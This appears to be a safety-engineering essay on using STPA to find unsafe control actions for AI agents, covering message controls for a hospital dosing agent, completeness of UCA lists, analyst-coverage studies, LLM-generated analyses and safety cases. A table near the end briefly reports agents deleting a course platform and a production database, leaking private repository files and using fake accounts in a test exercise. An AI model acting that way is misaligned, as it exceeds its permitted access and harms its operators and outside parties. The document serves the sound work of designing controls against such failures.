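The hospital could let the agent send only fixed templates, just as standard phraseology limits what air traffic controllers say. A dose message might have slots for the patient, the weight, the dose in milligrams, the strength of the solution, the volume and the time of the last dose. The hospital's software would fill in the slots from its records and do the arithmetic. STPA's checks on settings would then apply to the message. Because the template always includes the strength, the nurse could also notice if the label on the solution doesn't match.

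The drawback of a template is that messages can't include anything it leaves out. If a child has just vomited up a medicine, the nurse may need to know whether to repeat the dose, but a form with six slots has no place for that answer. Adding a free-text box would solve this but bring back the original problem. A template also shows only what the records contain, so the earlier dose from the emergency department would still be missing if nobody had entered it.

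Requiring approval before each message is sent leaves the agent free to write anything, but it takes time. If nurses ask 200 questions a day and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer, the checking takes almost seven hours, and a child in pain has to wait for it. If a correct warning is still in the queue when the nurse gives the dose, it belongs in the table as a "too late" entry.

The pharmacist also needs to know the context. Someone who sees only "inject 2 mL" can't tell which solution the nurse has taken. The persuasion experiments also suggest that a well-argued mistake may convince the approver too, since they read the same message. Approval therefore makes most sense for rare messages with serious consequences, where the approver has time to check the records as well as the text.

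Limits on recipients are the easiest of the three to enforce. The hospital could let the agent write only to nurses who are on duty in the ward, which software can check instantly. A similar limit would have prevented the messages to the maintainer if it also covered posts on websites and newly created accounts. AISI is building finer controls on network access into its hacking exercises. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

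This limit does not prevent bad advice to the right nurse, and it can block a message that someone badly needs. If the agent notices that several children have reacted to the same batch of a drug, the hospital's pharmacy and other wards should hear about it. The hospital can add one fixed address to the list, where a person reads such reports and decides whom to tell, rather than open the list to everyone. This delays the warning, and the hospital has to make sure that someone reads the reports at night.

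None of the three measures fully accounts for which strength of solution the nurse is holding. To address this, the hospital can require the nurse to scan the label before the software gives advice. The software then shows a volume only for the scanned strength. Scanning takes a few seconds per dose. In an emergency, or when the scanner is broken, the nurse would need another way to get the volume, such as a printed wall chart.

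## Can a list of unsafe control actions be shown to be complete?

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) "provably complete", meaning that there is no fifth type. They are right, but the types are only the columns of a UCA table, and a table with all four columns could still be missing most of its rows.

### What the proof covers

Leveson and Thomas don't give a proof next to the claim, but one is easy to reconstruct. In any situation, a controller either gives a command or doesn't. If withholding the command leads to a hazard, the entry belongs under "not provided".

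If the controller gives the command, we can describe it as (*u*, *s*, *e*), where *u* is its content, including any settings, *s* is when it starts and *e* is when it ends. Suppose it leads to a hazard. Then at least one of these is true:

- No choice of start and end would have made *u* safe in this situation, so the entry belongs under "provided".
- Some choice would have been safe, but none that starts at *s*. The command came too early, too late or out of order.
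- A command that starts at *s* could have been safe, but not one that ends at *e*. The controller stopped it too soon or applied it too long.

Apparent counterexamples also fit. If a controller gives the same command twice, the second is a new command whose context includes the first. A command sent to the wrong recipient fits because the recipient is part of *u*.

Other ways of dividing UCAs are just as complete. Thomas uses two types in his formal method, "provided" and "not provided", and considers timing afterwards. The checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) has six types because it separates wrong timing from wrong order, and stopping early from going on too long. A single type, "the command or its absence leads to a hazard", would also be complete. Four types are more useful than one because they remind the analyst to think about omissions and timing.

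For the maintenance agent, *u* is the text of a shell command, and most of what can go wrong depends on that text. Nearly all the dangerous commands therefore belong in the "provided" column, and the proof doesn't help find them.

The proof also doesn't cover why UCAs occur, or harm that happens without one, as when the door's motor has no power. Analysts look for both in the fourth step.

### What else has to be complete

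A list can have all four columns and still leave out a hazard, a control action, a context or a combination of actions. These gaps are easier to rule out for the train door than for the maintenance agent:

| What has to be complete | Train door | Maintenance agent with a shell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards | The railway decides which losses count, and three hazards follow from them. | The company lists harm to its own records and customers, but may forget that the server could attack another company's network. |
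| Control actions | The designers built four commands. | The shell accepts any text. |
| Contexts | Four variables give 16 combinations, if no relevant variable is missing. | The relevant variables depend on the command. |
| Combinations | The door controller and the driver can each do only a few things. | The agent can combine its own steps with those of scripts and other agents. |

The hazards depend partly on which losses the stakeholders decide matter. Nobody can prove that they chose correctly, but they can write down their choice and ask the people affected whether anything is missing. An engineer can check the list of control actions against the design. Contexts are harder to check because a missing variable leaves no visible gap in the table.

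### What Thomas's method guarantees

Once these inputs are fixed, an analyst using Thomas's formal method can prove that the list omits no hazardous control action, because a program generates every combination of controller, type, command and context.

Engineers then remove the harmless candidates, and they can still remove a dangerous one by mistake. In his thesis, Thomas says software could do this step if it had a complete and accurate model of every component's behaviour. Such models usually don't exist early in development, and models of physical parts only approximate reality.

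A missing variable can also make an entry wrong. Thomas's table for the train door records whether the train is at a platform but not which side the platform is on, so it lists opening the doors at a platform as safe. If the controller opens the left doors when the platform is on the right, passengers could step out onto the track. None of the 128 candidates describes this case. Adding a variable for the side doubles the candidates to 256 and splits the "safe" row into a safe one and a hazardous one.

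The completeness guarantee requires a full set of commands for each controller, and nobody can write one down for an agent with a shell. The set of controllers isn't fixed either, because the agent can write a script that keeps issuing commands by itself. An "anything else" class would make the set of commands formally complete, but engineers would have to judge everything in that class as a single command. Rice's theorem also rules out a program that could always sort the commands in that class correctly into safe and unsafe.

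The company can regain the guarantee by replacing the shell with the three narrow tools described earlier. Suppose five yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether the temporary folder holds the only copy of a customer record. If we ignore the setting for the age of the logs, there are 3 × 2 × 2⁵ = 192 candidates. An engineer who judges one a minute would finish in just over three hours, not counting the time needed to consider delays.

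The method can be valuable even when nobody can be sure the inputs are complete. Thomas reports that using it on spacecraft and the air transportation system revealed safety requirements that developers had never considered during normal development.

### How much do analysts find in practice?

Leveson and Thomas say in the STPA Handbook that in every evaluation comparing STPA with older methods such as fault trees, STPA found all the scenarios they found and many more. In some cases there had been an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. These cases are a good test because the analysts couldn't work backwards from the accident. However, the handbook gives no figures for these evaluations and refers readers to workshop presentations.

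A comparison published about three months before the handbook had a different result. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a car system that warns the driver of a possible collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They compared STPA with failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA), in which analysts go through a system's components and ask how each could fail. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, but only 13 were the same:

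| Found by | Hazards |
| --- | --- |
| Both methods | 13 |
| STPA only | 9 |
| FMEA only | 8 |
| Total | 30 |

STPA therefore missed 8 of the 30, or about 27 percent. For example, only the FMEA list includes an attacker who impersonates a measurement device. The study uses "hazard" more broadly than the handbook does, and many of its entries, such as a missing brake signal, are closer to UCAs.

The study covered only one system, and Sulaman carried out the STPA alone. Some STPA entries were also broad enough to match two FMEA entries, so the size of the overlap depends on how finely each list divides the same problems. But one counterexample is enough to show that STPA doesn't always find everything other methods find.

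The same analyst may not produce the same list twice. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, measured how consistent analysts were when they repeated an assessment and how well their results matched a reference standard. Analysts identified more risks with STPA than with the two other methods tested, but STPA's consistency and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the other methods did no better. If an analyst's second list contains valid risks missing from the first, the first was incomplete.

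*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods by having a different analyst apply each one to the same hypothetical work system. Measured against a benchmark analysis, STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But because only one analyst used each method, the result may reflect that person's skill as much as the method.

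People also write the benchmarks, so the benchmarks can be incomplete too. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied a method that competes with STPA. When experts reviewed the participants' "false alarms", they found that some might be real risks. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined results were much more accurate, so combining several people's lists would probably help with STPA as well.

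None of these studies involved an AI agent. Coverage is probably worse for an agent with a shell, because the analysts who studied the car system had a fixed set of signals to work through.

A company could test this by having analysts list unsafe control actions from a description of an agent's setup as it was before an accident they haven't heard of. An entry should count as predicting the accident only if it is specific enough to suggest a safeguard. Otherwise, "runs commands that exceed the scope of the task" would count as predicting almost every accident.

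### Lists generated by language models

Language models can produce long lists quickly. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they were effective at working through its six-part checklist, but this is easier than identifying which actions to check.

A list may be long only because the user asked for a long one. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), the user chooses how many UCAs the model should generate, and the prompt includes that number.

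One of that study's experiments tested whether a model could link hazards to losses in five of the handbook's examples, with 75 pairs in total. On four examples it scored between 88 and 100 percent on a measure that penalises both missed and false links. On the fifth, a radiation therapy system, it scored 66.7 percent because it found all the handbook's links but proposed an equal number that the handbook didn't include. The researchers argue that their method can find links that the handbook's experts missed, so some of these extra links may be correct.

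The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, goes further toward completeness, because its code creates a slot for every UCA type. Tetteh and colleagues call this "completeness by construction". They then gave four models the same description of the tool itself and had each one analyze it. The table shows the results, with the number of control actions worked out by dividing the UCA entries by four:

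| Model | UCA entries | Control actions | Constraints | Principles covered, out of 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 12 | 38 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 12 | 25 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 32 | 125 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 62 | 241 | 17 |

The code created four slots for each control action a model listed and none for actions the model left out. Claude Sonnet 4's analysis had about five times as many actions as GPT-4o's. The tool writes one constraint for each slot that the model doesn't mark as "not applicable". Judging by the number of constraints, GPT-4o mini seems to have ruled out 23 of its 48 slots and GPT-4o only 10.

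The last column is a rough measure of quality. The researchers had written 21 principles for tools of this kind, such as not inventing safety standards, and used keywords to check which ones each analysis reflected. Claude Sonnet 4's analysis covered 17, and the other three models' analyses added none.

Getting the same result repeatedly isn't evidence of completeness either. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 entries in each of three runs with different random seeds, about half of Claude Sonnet 4's average.

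These are older models, and current ones may well list more actions. But no safety engineers analyzed the same systems independently, so we don't know how many important UCAs the tool missed. Tetteh and colleagues call a comparison with experts the most important validation still to be done.

### Estimating what two analysts missed

Two analysts who work separately can estimate how many UCAs both of them missed. Suppose one finds 30 UCAs, the other finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40.

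The second analyst found 15 of the first analyst's 30, or half. If that analyst finds half of all the UCAs, then the 25 on the second list are half of the total, which must be 50. In general,

> estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (30 × 25) / 15 = 50.

By this estimate, there are 10 UCAs that neither analyst found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release the fish they catch, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

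The same calculation for the collision system gives 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards, of which the two methods found 30.

The estimate assumes that the analysts find UCAs independently and that every UCA is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is realistic. For example, if neither analyst has heard of Windows junctions, both will miss every UCA that involves one. If there are 50 more UCAs of this kind, the true total is 100, but the two lists don't change, so the estimate is still 50.

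Obvious UCAs cause a similar error. Suppose 12 of the 15 shared entries are so obvious that anyone would have found them. Without those 12, the lists have 18 and 13 entries, with 3 in common. The estimate for the less obvious UCAs is then 18 × 13 / 3 = 78. Adding back the 12 obvious ones gives a total of 90 instead of 50.

Data from Tetteh and colleagues show the same problem. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 covered 17 of the 21 principles and Claude Sonnet 4 covered 16. Together they covered 18, with 15 in common. The formula estimates the total as 17 × 16 / 15, or about 18, which suggests that nothing is missing. Three principles were missing, although the keyword search may have overlooked some that the models expressed in other words.

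The estimate can also be too high if two people describe the same UCA differently and nobody notices, because the overlap then looks smaller than it is. In Tetteh and colleagues' tests, a program that compared words found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than one that compared meanings. If a program recognised only 6 of the 15 shared UCAs in the example, the estimate would rise to 30 × 25 / 6 = 125.

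A small overlap, once someone has checked the matches by hand, is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a large one is only weak evidence that the list is complete, especially if the analysts have similar backgrounds or are similar language models. The accountant who keeps files in `/data/old` might find fewer UCAs than a second engineer, but is more likely to find one that the first engineer missed.

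For an agent with a shell, the total number of unsafe control actions depends on how finely the analyst divides them. An analyst can always split an entry such as "deletes customer records" into narrower ones, so two analysts have to agree on the level of detail before they compare lists.

### Should anyone call a list complete?

The argument for calling a list "complete" is that completeness relative to a stated model helps reviewers. If an engineer says the table covers all 16 contexts for the train door, a reviewer can count the rows and then focus on whether the four variables are the right ones. With an informal list, the reviewer has to look for every kind of mistake at once.

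The conditions on such a claim can get lost. An engineer might write that the list is complete for three tools and five variables, and a manager might tell the board that the company has identified every unsafe action. Tetteh and colleagues guard against this by forbidding their tool to state or imply that an analysis is complete. Its output must also include the number of UCAs and control actions covered and a warning that there may be other hazards. An automatic check flags overconfident words, including "complete". These rules are sensible for text that a language model writes, but a strict ban would also rule out the engineer's true and useful statement about the 16 contexts.

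Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as iterative, so analysts can revise earlier results as they learn more. Accidents are one source of revisions, and a reviewer can ask which part of the analysis would have been missing. For four incidents described earlier, the answers might be:

| Incident | Likely gap in a list written beforehand |
| --- | --- |
| An agent deleted Alexey Grigorev's course platform. | A context variable: whether the Terraform state file is the current one |
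| An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. | A control action: sending a delete command directly to the hosting company's API |
| An agent leaked private files from GitHub. | A combination: reading a private repository and then publishing to a public one |
| An agent used fake accounts in a UK AI Security Institute exercise. | A hazard: harm to people outside the exercise |

Adding one entry for each accident isn't enough. A new variable can make old judgements wrong, as the platform side did for the train door, so the analyst has to recheck the affected rows. The analyst also has to revise the list when the agent gets a new tool, even if nothing has gone wrong.

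If software blocks every action that isn't on an approved list, the company can find gaps in its list of unsafe actions by reviewing the blocked attempts rather than waiting for accidents. Some attempts will be harmless requests for a missing tool, but others will be dangerous actions that no analyst thought of.

Treating the list as permanently unfinished also has a drawback, because a company has to decide at some point whether to use the agent. It can base that decision on a dated version of the list, with a statement of what it covers. For narrow tools, the company can claim that the list is complete relative to the model. For a shell, it should present the entries as known dangers and not claim to have covered the rest.

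### What a safety case can cite

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can cite a UCA list as evidence of what the analysts examined. For the maintenance agent with three tools, a justified claim might be:

> Two engineers judged all 192 combinations of tool, type and context in version 4 of the interface against hazards M-1, M-2 and M-3. They also considered early and late use of each tool. The appendix lists the five variables, the reasons for every "no hazard" entry and the combinations of steps that the engineers examined.

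The safety case needs separate evidence that the agent can act only through those three tools, such as the results of attempts to bypass the interface. The UCA table can't provide this evidence because it is built from an assumed list of tools.

The company shouldn't cite the "provably complete" types or the number of entries as evidence that it has found every UCA. It can report the two-analyst estimate if it also explains why shared blind spots could make the estimate too low. If the estimate is 50 and the analysts have found 40, the company should state in the safety case that the list is probably missing about 10 UCAs and may be missing many more.
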